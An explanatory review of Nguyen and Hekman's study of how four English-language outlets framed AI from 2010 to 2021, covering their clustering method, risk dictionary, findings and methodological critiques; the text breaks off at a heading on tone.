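# Nguyen and Hekman's "The news framing of artificial intelligence"

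## What did Nguyen and Hekman set out to learn about AI in the news?

In their 2022 research article *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Utrecht researchers Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman examined how The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo wrote about AI between January 2010 and May 2021. They found that within a few years in the mid-2010s, AI went from being a niche subject to appearing in most areas of the news, and that the coverage became more critical over time.

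Nguyen is an assistant professor of digital literacy and digital methods at Utrecht University. His university profile lists his current subject as the "public epistemologies" of AI and datafication, or roughly how the public comes to know, or think it knows, what these systems do. Hekman works at the University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, in a research group on human experience and media design that studies how people use digital media. In an earlier design paper, *Towards a pattern library for algorithmic affordances*, Hekman, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) collected controls that let users steer a recommendation engine, partly to help people better understand how it works. The news study also concerns public understanding, but looks at what people can learn about such systems from the press.

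The journal AI & Society received the manuscript on 27 July 2021, about two months after the end of the period the study covers, and accepted it on 17 May 2022. The article went online on 23 June 2022. According to Utrecht University, Nguyen gave a talk on it at the Data Power conference the same day. The journal placed the article in its April 2024 issue, so some authors cite it as 2022 and others as 2024, the year Utrecht University uses. The later date can mislead because every news article in the study predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

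### One story, two frames

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to read mammograms. One newspaper leads with shorter waiting lists and lower costs, quotes the hospital's director, and notes near the end that the developers trained the system mostly on scans of white women. Another opens with the training data, quotes a patient whose tumour the software missed, and leaves the savings for the last paragraph. Both stories may be accurate, but they use different news frames. A news frame is the angle a writer gives a story by stressing some aspects of the subject and leaving others in the background. *Retain or Reframe?* (2025), a paper on analysing frames by computer, gives the example of immigration, which a reporter can describe as an "economic burden" or a "humanitarian crisis".

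Much framing research goes back to the political communication scholar Robert Entman. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selection and salience. A writer selects certain parts of reality and makes them more noticeable or memorable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters identified events such as civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

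By Entman's definition, the two mammogram stories frame AI very differently. In the savings story, the problem is the waiting list and AI is the remedy. In the bias story, AI is the problem, unbalanced training data is the cause, unequal care is the moral wrong, and the remedy might be independent testing before any hospital buys the system. Entman did not expect every text to contain all four elements, but an analyst following him would look for them.

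Nguyen and Hekman use a looser definition, which they take from *Frames Beyond Words*, a study of newspaper coverage of nuclear power by Burscher, Vliegenthart and de Vreese (2016). It defines a frame as an "emphasis in salience of some elements of a story above others", which communication scholars call an emphasis frame. Entman and Burscher's team both illustrate the effect of framing with the same finding about HIV and AIDS. A majority of the public supported the rights of people with the disease when the issue was framed as one of civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it was framed as one of public health.

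The best-known framing experiment, which Entman also retells, works somewhat differently. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did. The experiment changed only the wording, whereas with an emphasis frame the facts can also vary from story to story. That is closer to how newspapers work, but it makes a frame harder to distinguish from a mere topic.

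Burscher and colleagues themselves call emphasis framing "a rather broad form of news framing", but they had a practical reason to prefer it. Some earlier researchers had coded Entman's elements by hand and then grouped articles by those codes. Burscher's team acknowledge that this captures frames better, but someone has to define and code the elements for every new issue. Emphasis affects which words an article uses, and a computer can group thousands of articles by their words. Nguyen and Hekman used this method to find the 14 frames they report. The drawback is that an article can fall under a label such as "A.I. & Healthcare" without naming any problem, cause or cure. Both mammogram stories would probably end up under that label.

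Framing concerns the content of news stories, so it is also distinct from agenda-setting, which concerns how much attention an issue gets. If a newspaper that ran five stories about AI last year runs fifty this year, AI has moved up the agenda, whatever the stories contain. Nguyen and Hekman discuss and track both, counting each year's articles and sorting them by content.

### AI and the four data risks

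Nguyen and Hekman use "AI" as an umbrella term for automated digital systems that use algorithms to classify, recommend and make decisions, and that can learn from the data they work on. They accept that any definition will be contestable. Theirs centres on data, which suits the systems people were arguing about in the 2010s, such as recommender systems in dating apps, automated mortgage decisions and facial recognition. This focus is probably also why they use the term "data risks" for the four risks they single out, where others would write "AI risks".

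| Data risk | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data bias | Discrimination by automated systems, often because of skewed data | Software that scans job applications and reproduces sexist biases |
| Surveillance | Loss of privacy through large-scale data collection | Systems that monitor a population and rank individuals |
| Information disorder | False or manipulative content in public debate | Deepfakes and "fake news" |
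| Cyber-war and cyber-crime | Military or criminal uses of AI, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Hacking attacks that use AI tools |

Nguyen and Hekman say that the list is not exhaustive and that some cases fit none of the categories. Two omissions seem important. One is job losses, although they discuss these as a possible threat to social stability and treat the automation of labour as a frame. The other is the worry that people could lose control of AI systems altogether, which had been common in AI journalism for years by the time they wrote.

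### What earlier studies had covered

Nguyen and Hekman saw that few studies dealt specifically with the news framing of AI. They discuss two pieces of work at some length.

In *The AI doctor will see you now*, Bunz and Braghieri (2022) collected 365 articles on AI and medicine that The Wall Street Journal, The Daily Telegraph and The Guardian published between 1980 and October 2019. They looked closely at only 11 of the articles from the years up to 2014. In one, a 1984 article about a diagnostic program called Puff, a lung specialist said he was more likely than Puff to make a human error. For 2015 to 2019, they removed duplicates and examined all 171 remaining articles. The AI replaced the doctor in 47 articles and outperformed the doctor in 49, and the writer addressed the AI as a person in 42. They found no cases of this last kind in 2015, but by 2019 it was the most common of the three.

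Nguyen and Hekman summarise this work by saying that journalists often portray AI as somehow superior to human experts. That is fair if "often" is not taken to mean "usually", because 62% of the recent articles did none of the three things. Almost half of the Wall Street Journal's articles did at least one, compared with 31% at the Telegraph and 29% at the Guardian. Nguyen and Hekman's main concern is responsibility. If a reporter writes about an AI system as a superior kind of person, readers may forget that people built it and that it can carry their biases, and the builders can more easily avoid questions about what it does.

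The other work comes from a team at Sciences Po in Paris, centred on the sociologists Maxime Crépel and Dominique Cardon, who used computational methods to study five years of British and American press coverage. *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of criticism. Journalists' criticism of algorithms tends to be about present harms: bias, discrimination, surveillance, censorship and the spread of inappropriate content, while their criticism of robots and "AI" tends to be about the future and whether people will be able to control machines that match or exceed human abilities. The team call the second kind prophetic, and *Criticism and Prophecy in media coverage of AI Controversies* connects it with science fiction and religious concerns.

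The four data risks cover the Paris team's two kinds of criticism unevenly. Bias and surveillance come directly from the present-day criticism of algorithms, and information disorder is close to it. The prophetic criticism has hardly any counterpart among the four, except perhaps the military side of cyber-war. So when Nguyen and Hekman report that coverage mentions more risks over time, they are mostly measuring the present-day criticism.

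Nguyen and Hekman's own complaint about the Paris study is that it does not explicitly link news framing to critical data literacy. The two studies use similar methods but differ in what their authors want to conclude.

The gap was also somewhat narrower than Nguyen and Hekman suggest. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević had already examined how the media portray the ethical issues of AI in *AI in the headlines*, published in the same journal, AI & Society. *Mapping the public debate on ethical concerns* (2019) dealt with algorithms in mainstream media, and Brantner and Saurwein (2021) with media coverage of automation, its risks and who is responsible for them. Nguyen and Hekman cite none of the three. They could still offer breadth by covering more than a decade of news and every field in which AI appeared, linking frames to particular risks, and looking at the people who wrote the stories.

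### The three research questions

Nguyen and Hekman asked how news outlets frame AI, which risks appear most often in the coverage, and which journalists and opinion leaders produce it. They described what they thought was "likely" rather than stating formal hypotheses. They expected coverage to spread into more areas of society over the years. They also expected more talk of risk, a change in tone, and more attention to AI as a policy issue after several scandals and growing government scrutiny of the big technology companies. Because AI was a complicated niche subject that only gradually reached a wider public, they thought a fairly small group of people might be writing most of the coverage.

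To answer their question about risks, Nguyen and Hekman searched the articles only for the four data risks. They can therefore rank those four against each other, but they cannot tell whether another risk came up more often than all of them. For example, their study does not show whether the press worried more about bias or about unemployment.

Nguyen and Hekman ask who writes the news about AI because they want to know who dominates public discussion of technology. If a handful of specialists write much of the coverage, their contacts and interests could shape what everyone else reads about AI.

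### The argument about critical data literacy

All three questions rest on a claim about what journalism is good for. Nguyen and Hekman define critical data literacy as the ability to understand and question how data and automated systems affect people and power. Being good with numbers is only a small part of it. Someone with this literacy would know, for example, that an automated system may be sorting job applications, and would ask who gains from that and who might lose out unfairly.

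Nguyen and Hekman argue that data-driven systems now make decisions about people who have little idea how the systems work. They cite a 2019 UK survey in which almost half of the respondents had a relatively accurate understanding of AI but many held distorted views of its impact. Accessible information can prompt people to think more critically, and news outlets still supply much of it. Social media have not made these outlets irrelevant, they argue, since even whistle-blowers such as Edward Snowden relied on conventional news media to reach a broad public. They conclude that critical reporting on AI can help build critical data literacy. Journalists therefore need a sound conceptual grasp of AI themselves, which Nguyen and Hekman would like their training to include.

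Each of these steps is plausible, but the study does not test the ones that involve readers. Nguyen and Hekman analysed news texts and did not survey or interview the people who read them. They describe their results as mostly descriptive and call for research on audiences. Entman warned in 1993 that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences what the audience thinks, because people take in new information through ideas they already hold. *Retain or Reframe?* similarly starts from the observation that audiences actively reorganise what they read. Someone who has followed ten years of stories about biased algorithms may well understand such systems better, or may just have come to distrust them, which is not the same as literacy. It would take a study of readers to tell which has happened.

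## How did they sort 3,098 articles into frames, and does the method find frames?

The computer grouped the articles by their words, and Nguyen and Hekman then named each group with the help of its most typical words. This is a good way to find which areas of life AI news covers. Researchers disagree on whether such groups are frames or just topics, and the case for calling them topics is fairly strong.

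### The corpus

Nguyen and Hekman chose four outlets for their international scope and their focus on technology. They searched the outlets for "A.I.", "AI" and "artificial intelligence", and kept articles that used one of these terms at least twice in the body, or at least once in the title or short description. That left 1,249 articles from the Guardian, 701 from Gizmodo, 694 from Wired and 454 from the New York Times. The Guardian supplies 40% of the corpus and the New York Times 15%, so any figure for the whole corpus reflects the Guardian's coverage more than any other outlet's.

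The inclusion rule is lenient enough to admit a film review that mentions AI twice, and Nguyen and Hekman acknowledge that their articles range from passing mentions to in-depth reporting. Burscher and colleagues also required two mentions in their study of nuclear power, but at least one had to be in the headline or the opening paragraph, to make sure that nuclear power was the main topic.

### From words to clusters

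The computer treats each article as a collection of words and ignores their order. Nguyen and Hekman kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, removed very common function words, and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "robots" counts as "robot". They then dropped words that occurred in fewer than five articles, which are too rare to connect many articles, and words that occurred in more than 40% of them (about 1,239), which are too common to distinguish one article from another. The upper limit probably explains why neither "technology" nor "data" appears in the published lists of top words.

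The remaining words receive TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that are frequent in one article but rare in the corpus. The basic formula is:

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in article d, N is the number of articles in the corpus, and df(t) is the number of articles that contain t. In an invented example, an article uses "patient" and "software" six times each, and 155 of the 3,098 articles contain "patient" while 1,033 contain "software". "Patient" then gets a weight of 6 × ln(3,098/155), or about 18.0, and "software" gets about 6.6. Software packages use slightly different versions of this formula, and Nguyen and Hekman do not say which one they used.

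Each article is now a long row of weights, one for every word, and so a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are words. K-means clustering divides these points into k groups in a way that makes the following sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ Σₓ ‖x − μᵢ‖²

The inner sum runs over the articles x in cluster i, μᵢ is the average of those articles, and the bars stand for distance. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each article to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its articles and repeats both steps until no article changes cluster.

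Here is a second invented example, with four articles and only two words:

| Article | Weight of "patient" | Weight of "driver" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 6 |

Suppose k is 2 and the algorithm happens to start with A and B as its centres. C and D are both closer to B than to A, so the first cluster contains only A and the second contains B, C and D. The centre of the second cluster moves to (3, 5). B is now about 5.7 from that centre but only 2 from A, so it joins A's cluster. The centres move to (8, 1) and (1, 7), no other article changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with two medical articles in one cluster and two about driving in the other.

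The researcher has to choose k, the number of clusters, beforehand. Nguyen and Hekman used the elbow method, which means running the analysis with different numbers of clusters and looking for the point after which extra clusters bring little improvement. In the invented example, J is 91 with one cluster, 6 with two, 2 with three and 0 with four, so the bend, or elbow, is at two. For the real corpus they chose 14 clusters, but they do not show the curve, so readers cannot judge how sharp the bend was. K-means results can also vary somewhat with the starting point. Burscher and colleagues ran each analysis ten times and kept the best result, but Nguyen and Hekman do not mention doing this.

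They then used each cluster's top ten words to help label it. The cluster with "health", "medical", "care" and "cancer" was easy to label "A.I. & Healthcare", but it must have been harder to settle on "A.I. & Research" for the one that starts with "brain", "quantum", "science" and "language". Burscher and colleagues concede that this kind of interpretation makes it misleading to call the method completely inductive, or driven by the data alone.

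K-means also puts every article into exactly one cluster. *A Survey of Computational Framing Analysis Approaches* (Ali and Hassan, 2022) describes this as a main difference from topic models, which can assign an article to several topics at once. In the AI corpus, a story about biased hospital software has to count as either healthcare or governance. Articles that fit no cluster well must still be assigned to one. The largest cluster, "Robots in Culture", has 691 articles and covers AI in the arts as well as its general presence in society, so it may partly consist of articles that didn't fit elsewhere.

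### Risks, tone and authors

Nguyen and Hekman used a dictionary method for the four data risks. They read 180 articles and listed phrases that signalled each risk, such as "privacy" for surveillance, "fake news" for information disorder and "racism" for data bias. A computer then searched all the articles for these phrases, and one article could count towards several risks. The weakness is that these phrases can appear in passages unrelated to AI. An interview that touches on racism in Hollywood could count as a reference to data bias, and a promotional piece about a phone that protects your privacy could count as a reference to surveillance. Nguyen and Hekman published only examples from the dictionary, so other researchers would need to ask them for the full list to repeat the count.

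Nguyen and Hekman measured tone with Latent Semantic Scaling, a technique Kohei Watanabe published in 2020. It starts from a short list of clearly positive and negative words, then scores each word in the corpus by whether it occurs in contexts more like those of the positive words or the negative ones. An article's sentiment score is roughly the average score of its words. Burscher and colleagues instead used a ready-made lexicon of about 155,000 words with fixed scores. Watanabe's approach has the advantage that it can adapt to the language of technology news, where "disruptive" may well be a compliment.

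The score reflects the wording of the whole article, so a story about a war may score as negative even if the AI in it does nothing wrong. The scores also seem to be standardised, since they centre on zero with a spread of about one. If so, zero means average for this corpus, which could be quite different from neutral.

To study who writes the news, Nguyen and Hekman took the writers' names from the articles and used Gephi, network visualisation software, to draw a network of which writers contributed to more than one outlet. The network does not show whom the writers quoted, although a scientist or executive who appears in a hundred stories may influence the coverage more than most of the writers do.

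The design is mainly quantitative. People read articles at the start to build the risk dictionary and at the end to check the results.

### How well people and computer agreed

To check the automated analysis, two researchers coded a random sample of 210 articles for the dominant frame and the risks present. Nguyen and Hekman report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for the two human coders and the automated analysis. They also report that the coders agreed with the computer on the frame in 90% of cases and that agreement on the risks was equally high.

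The wording leaves it unclear whether the 0.82 measures agreement between the two people or among all three "coders", including the computer. Burscher and colleagues also had people code 210 articles and also report an alpha of .82, which measures agreement between two people on the 32 articles that both had coded. If Nguyen and Hekman followed them here too, the figure shows only that the human coders agreed with each other.

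The 90% is easier to interpret. Two coders who assigned the 14 labels at random, in proportion to cluster size, would agree on about 12% of articles. After correcting for chance, 90% agreement corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.89, which is very good. But it is an average, and a sample of 210 would contain only about five articles from the smallest cluster, on autonomous vehicles. Nguyen and Hekman also do not say whether the coders knew the computer's answer, or whether they could reply that none of the 14 labels fitted, as the coders in the nuclear power study could.

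### The method it was modelled on

Burscher and colleagues tested how much it matters which words are used for clustering. They clustered 4,286 newspaper articles about nuclear power twice, each time into seven groups. The first time, they used all the words in each article. The second time, they used only the nouns, adjectives and adverbs from the title and opening paragraph, excluding the names of people, places and organisations.

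When the computer used all the words, it tended to group articles by place and event. Weapons development in Iran formed one cluster and weapons development in India and North Korea another, and Chernobyl and Fukushima formed separate clusters although both were about accidents. When the computer used only the selected words, most clusters were about general aspects of the issue, such as waste, accidents or cost, and its agreement with human coders rose from an alpha of .52 to .71.

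| | Nuclear power, all words | Nuclear power, selected words | AI news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the article | Whole text | Title and opening paragraph | No restriction reported |
| Word classes | All | Nouns, adjectives, adverbs | Nouns, verbs, adjectives |
| Names | Kept | Removed | No removal reported |
| Number of clusters | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Agreement between people and computer | Alpha .52 | Alpha .71 | 90% of articles |

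Nguyen and Hekman cite this study as their model but seem to have adopted only part of the better version. They do not report limiting the analysis to titles and opening paragraphs, and they kept verbs, which Burscher and colleagues left out because they thought verbs add little to a frame.

Nguyen and Hekman write that they selected word classes by named entity recognition, but that is a technique for finding names. The usual tool for picking out nouns and verbs is part-of-speech tagging, and spaCy, the software library they used, does both. SpaCy labels proper nouns such as "China" and "Google" separately from ordinary nouns, so if they kept only the ordinary ones, they may have removed most names unintentionally. They do not say that they removed any names, and "Chinese" and "American" are among the top words of their cluster on China and international politics. However, "China" is not,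 and none of the 14 lists contains the name of a company, person or country. Removing most names would have avoided the worst problem of the all-words version.

It is hard to say how much the remaining differences matter. Burscher and colleagues changed three things at once, so their experiment does not show which change produced the improvement.

### Are the clusters frames or topics?

The nuclear power clusters also drew criticism. In *Developing a synthetic news corpus to validate generic frame detection methods*, Chan, Freudenthaler and Müller (2024) discuss an objection by Guo and colleagues, who call groups like these "topic-like frames" and give "Safety of nuclear plants" as an example. This is a topic, which a journalist could write about to reassure readers or to alarm them. Chan and colleagues argue that a frame includes an intention to promote some view of the matter, and that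 a method for detecting frames should be able to distinguish between frames within the same topic.

Ali and Hassan cite an older experiment in which one headline presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a test of free speech and another as a safety concern. People who read the free-speech story were more tolerant of the rally. Like the two mammogram stories, these could easily end up in the same cluster.

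The problem may be more serious for some corpora than others. According to CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, a report on an EU-funded project, Tom Nicholls and Pepper Culpepper tested three automatic methods in 2020, including k-means with selected words. Chan and colleagues summarise their finding that another of the three, a structural topic model, could detect frames in a corpus with a narrow scope but extracted topics in a broad one. If the same is true of k-means, the breadth of AI news is a problem for the AI study. Nuclear power is one contested policy issue, whereas AI news includes chess, cancer, film trailers and drones, so differences in subject are likely to outweigh differences in angle.

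In *Capturing a News Frame*, Eisele, Heidenreich and colleagues (2023) tested how well three methods reproduced frames that people had coded by hand in Austrian newspaper coverage of the European Union. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant articles a method finds with the share of its selections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The topic model scored between .00 and .43, depending on the frame. Supervised classifiers, which learn from examples labelled by people, scored between .80 and .86 on the five frames with enough examples. Eisele and colleagues conclude that a topic model picks up patterns of word use and cannot distinguish frames from issues.

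Their test was hard for the topic model because it had to recover 14 categories that other researchers had defined in advance. Nguyen and Hekman derived their categories from the data and used a different algorithm, so the low scores do not apply directly to Nguyen and Hekman's results. The human coders in the Austrian study also struggled, with an alpha of only 0.17 when they had to mark which passages contained a frame at all.

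Nguyen and Hekman can reply that they never promised to find frames in Entman's stricter sense. They look for emphasis, and an article that focuses on AI in warfare does emphasise a different side of AI from one that focuses on AI in hospitals. Their coders also identified the same emphasis as the computer in nine out of ten cases.

The first half of this reply is sound as far as it goes, though it leaves the word "frame" with very little meaning. The second half is weaker, because coders who choose from the computer's list of categories can confirm that an article belongs under healthcare, but not that healthcare is a frame. The high agreement may even suggest that the categories are not frames. Nguyen and Hekman got better agreement than Burscher and colleagues with what looks like a less careful selection of words. The simplest explanation is that articles about cars and chess are easier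 to tell apart than articles about nuclear safety and nuclear waste.

The 14 clusters therefore seem best read as the contexts in which AI appears in the news. This reading does not weaken the finding that AI spread into more and more areas, because that finding is about contexts. But the clusters cannot show whether journalists presented medical AI, for example, as a breakthrough or a danger. For that, Nguyen and Hekman have to rely on the risk dictionary and the sentiment scores.

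Walter and Ophir, in *News Frame Analysis*, treat topics as the building blocks of frames and use an algorithm to group them into larger packages. Nguyen and Hekman also group their 14 clusters into four meta-frames, but these are broad subject areas such as politics and economics. By contrast, the frames in *A model of frame categories for analyzing media discourse of emerging technologies* (2025) include "Human-Like" for generative AI and "Revolutionary" for several technologies, either of which could appear in a story about hospitals, cars or films.

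### Language models as frame coders

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, use the order and context of words, so they might find what word counts miss. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, tested this on American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of them read 100 articles and used Entman's four elements to identify seven frames. They then coded another 100 articles by hand and compared their coding with that of several computer models. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, measures agreement beyond chance.

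| Coder | Is the article really about mpox? | Which frames does it contain? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, first round | .82 | .57 |
| Two people, after discussion | .97 | .84 |
| Naïve Bayes (word counts) | .90 | .28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .88 | .63 |

Naïve Bayes is a simple classifier that, like k-means on TF-IDF weights, ignores word order. It was slightly better than Claude at recognising what an article was about but far worse at recognising frames. Critics of word-based methods would predict this difference between topics and frames, though Naïve Bayes, unlike k-means, learned from labelled examples.

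Claude did slightly better than the two people did before they talked to each other, and clearly worse than they did afterwards. It had the most trouble with frames that the people also found difficult at first. Claude Sonnet 4 is from 2025 and much stronger models have come out since, so a newer model could probably score higher than .63.

Kunjar and colleagues also tried to find the frames by computer, which is closer to what Nguyen and Hekman did. A topic model's output overlapped with four of the seven human frames, but only as lists of keywords. A language model generated 11 frames with proper descriptions, and these matched five of the seven. But the same model coded articles differently when it used its own list than when it used the similar-looking human one. Kunjar and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the final interpretation to people.

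A language model that chooses its own labels can also be too specific. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025) gave a model some examples and asked it to name the frame of each article in a few words. The model produced more than 56,000 different frames, most of which rarely recurred. Such labels may well describe individual articles better than "A.I. & Healthcare" does, but there are too many to follow over eleven years of news, so a researcher studying trends would have to sort them into groups again.

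## What did they find about topics, risks, tone and journalists?

Nguyen and Hekman found AI in stories on almost every subject, from poker to trade policy, and more than half of the articles mentioned at least one of the four data risks. There is strong evidence that AI spread across the news. Partly because the articles also became longer, the evidence that coverage became more critical is weaker.

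### The 14 frames

The table groups the frames by meta-frame and gives some of the top words behind each label.

| Meta-frame | Frame | Articles | Some of its top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (629) | A.I. & Governance | 294 | facial, recognition, privacy, law |
| | A.I., Public Discourse & Information Disorder | 113 | fake, news, podcast, deepfake |
| | China, International Politics & A.I. Competition | 112 | Chinese, trade, security |
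| | A.I. Weapons | 110 | military, contract, letter, ban |
| Economics (704) | Automated Services & Products | 298 | app, assistant, voice, phone |
| | A.I. & Business | 236 | cloud, executive, market |
| | Automation of Labour | 93 | job, employment, productivity |
| | Autonomous Vehicles & Robots | 77 | car, driverless, road |
| Research and science (844) | A.I. & Research | 564 | brain, quantum, science |
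| | A.I. Technology Development | 179 | neural, chip, image |
| | A.I. & Healthcare | 101 | medical, cancer, patient |
| Society and culture (921) | Robots in Culture | 691 | robot, fiction, book, art |
| | A.I. in Entertainment | 130 | film, trailer, season, character |
| | A.I. & Games | 100 | chess, poker, champion |

The two largest frames, Robots in Culture and A.I. & Research, make up 40.5% of the corpus and are among the vaguest. Automation of Labour makes up only 3%, but the press may have covered jobs more than this figure suggests, since a report on a bank that replaces clerks with software could easily be counted as business.

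Some topic labels fit their words only loosely. Nguyen and Hekman describe "A.I. in Entertainment" as covering how AI changes creative industries such as film and music. But the topic's words, such as "trailer", "season" and "character", suggest that many of these articles are about films and series with AI in the plot.

The meta-frames are also a matter of judgement. Nguyen and Hekman concede that the borders between them are fuzzy, and that healthcare stories often connect scientific progress with economic potential. If they had put healthcare under economics, that group would have 805 articles and research 743, which would reverse their order. The ranking of the four meta-frames by size is therefore not very meaningful.

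Nguyen and Hekman treat promise and harm as a tension that runs through all the coverage, with a balance that varies by context. They named no frame "promise", "risk" or "ethics", though many readers would expect these themes. Ethics appears in the governance frame, where "ethical" is one of the top ten words, and in the data risks.

### From research subject to policy issue

The yearly number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that this may be a hype cycle like the earlier one for big data. That is possible, but they do not compare the counts with how much the outlets published overall, and in 2020 the pandemic may have left less room for other subjects. The rise is better supported than the fall, because Fast and Horvitz (2016) also found a steep rise from late 2009 in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of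 Artificial Intelligence*, which measured AI articles as a share of everything the New York Times published from 1986 to 2016.

In the first years of the corpus, articles mostly presented AI as a subject of research or an idea in culture. Coverage spread rapidly to other fields in 2013 and 2014. Coverage of regulation grew later, from 2 governance articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Since the top words of the governance frame include "facial", "recognition" and "privacy", much of this increase probably concerned face recognition rather than AI laws in general.

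The China frame became visible around 2016, when some writers began to describe an AI "arms race" or "cold war" between China and the United States. All 112 articles come from American and British outlets, so they show the rivalry from one side. A companion study, *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022), compared both sides using 3,055 texts from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The two newspapers gave similar accounts of AI's potential and versatility but differed clearly on risks and conflicts. The Washington Post was more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence.

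If the main study's four outlets had included a Hong Kong newspaper, the China frame might well have contained more about growth and less about threats.

### Which risks the articles mentioned

Data bias was mentioned in the most articles (931), followed by surveillance (756), cyber-war and cyber-crime (621), and information disorder (279). The next table gives the percentage of articles in each frame that mention each of these four risks. The last column gives the sum of the four counts per 100 articles, which can exceed 100 because one article may mention several risks.

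| Frame | Data bias | Surveillance | Cyber-war and cyber-crime | Information disorder | References per 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 69.4 | 59.5 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 158 |
| China | 39.3 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 8.0 | 158 |
| Weapons | 55.5 | 38.2 | 27.3 | 9.1 | 130 |
| Information disorder | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.0 | 57.5 | 118 |
| Business | 30.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 16.1 | 94 |
| Healthcare | 29.7 | 40.6 | 13.9 | 2.0 | 86 |
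| Research | 30.7 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 73 |
| Services and products | 19.5 | 34.6 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 71 |
| Labour | 39.8 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 1.1 | 68 |
| Robots in Culture | 22.4 | 14.5 | 22.3 | 6.1 | 65 |
| Vehicles | 18.2 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 60 |
| Entertainment | 20.8 | 8.5 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 52 |
| Technology development | 11.2 | 12.3 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 46 |
| Games | 11.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 29 |
| All articles | 30.1 | 24.4 | 20.0 | 9.0 | 84 |

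Stories in the governance and China frames mention risks at the same overall rate, but the mix of risks differs. Governance stories mostly mention bias and surveillance. Stories about China mention surveillance nearly as often, but they are more than three times as likely to mention cyber-war or cyber-crime. Nguyen and Hekman conclude that which risks appear in the news depends on the context and on who is in conflict with whom, which seems right.

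Some of these links are partly built in, though, because some of the same words were used both to group the articles and to detect the risks. "Privacy" is a top word of the governance cluster and also counts as a reference to surveillance. The same goes for "fake news" and the information disorder cluster. Even so, only 65 of that cluster's 113 articles contain a phrase for information disorder. Either the dictionary misses many ways of describing the problem, or a fair number of the articles are about something else. The cluster quite likely includes pages that merely announce a podcast episode, since "podcast" is among its top words.

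Surprisingly, healthcare stories mention surveillance more often than bias, even though Nguyen and Hekman illustrate data bias with medical AI that is less reliable for ethnic minorities. Perhaps this is because the privacy of patient records often comes up in stories about hospitals.

### Why do weapons stories mention bias so often?

In the weapons frame, 61 of 110 articles count as referring to data bias, a higher share than in any frame except governance. One possible reason is that "discrimination" is one of the published example phrases for data bias, but in the debate about weapons it often means telling soldiers from civilians. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, uses it this way when he argues that armed robots cannot "discriminate between combatants and non-combatants" well enough to satisfy the laws of war. A search for the word would count such a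 passage as a reference to racism or sexism in data.

This is conjecture, and another explanation is possible. The weapons cluster has "contract" and "letter" among its top words, which suggests many stories about technology workers protesting against military deals. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) is one. It quotes a petition against the industry's "harmful biases" and mentions Google's problems with staff diversity. The article does discuss bias, but that bias has little to do with how a drone picks its target. The validation sample of 210 articles would have included only seven or eight weapons stories, too few to show which explanation is right.

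The overall ranking probably stays the same either way. Without the weapons frame, data bias still leads surveillance by 870 articles to 714. For surveillance to come first in the whole corpus, about 19% of the data bias references would have to be false and all the surveillance references genuine. A longer list of surveillance phrases could also change the order.

### The risks the dictionary could not find

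The four data risks leave out job losses, loss of human control, extinction and accidents, so a story about a fatal driverless car crash counts as a risk story only if it also mentions something like hacking or privacy. This may be why vehicles come out as one of the less risky subjects. Data bias is the most frequent risk in the labour frame, but unemployment, the obvious risk there, was not among those counted.

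At least one of the missing risks, loss of control, was certainly in the news. Fast and Horvitz paid workers to read more than 8,000 New York Times paragraphs on AI and robots and mark the hopes and fears in each. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s, though it was still fairly rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years. Fear of AI's effect on jobs had also increased sharply in the most recent years.

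Leaving a category off a list of risks can change the results considerably. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used seven categories of risk for coverage from 2022 to 2024. Failures and limits of AI systems appeared in 20.0% of their American articles, and discrimination and toxic content in 20.2%. Those articles are from a later period, so they cannot show what the four outlets wrote before 2021.

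### Do research stories mention fewer risks?

Nguyen and Hekman write that stories about technological advances and fundamental research seem to discuss risks less often than stories about AI in use. They suggest that the downsides of a new technology may be hard to foresee, or seem distant, until someone turns it into a product.

Their numbers support this only in part. Technology development does have a low rate, with 46 references per 100 articles. But research has 73, more than three of the frames about AI in use: services and products (71), labour (68) and vehicles (60). Together, the research and technology development frames have 66 references per 100 articles, while the four frames on services, vehicles, labour and healthcare have 72, which is a small difference to support a claim about how journalists treat risk.

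Politics makes a much bigger difference. The four political frames average 146 references per 100 articles, and the other ten average 68. Journalists seem to have mentioned these risks mainly when AI had become a matter for governments, armies or regulators, whether or not people were already using the technology. The missing categories also affect this comparison, since counting accidents and unemployment would raise the figures for vehicles and labour.

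### Tone

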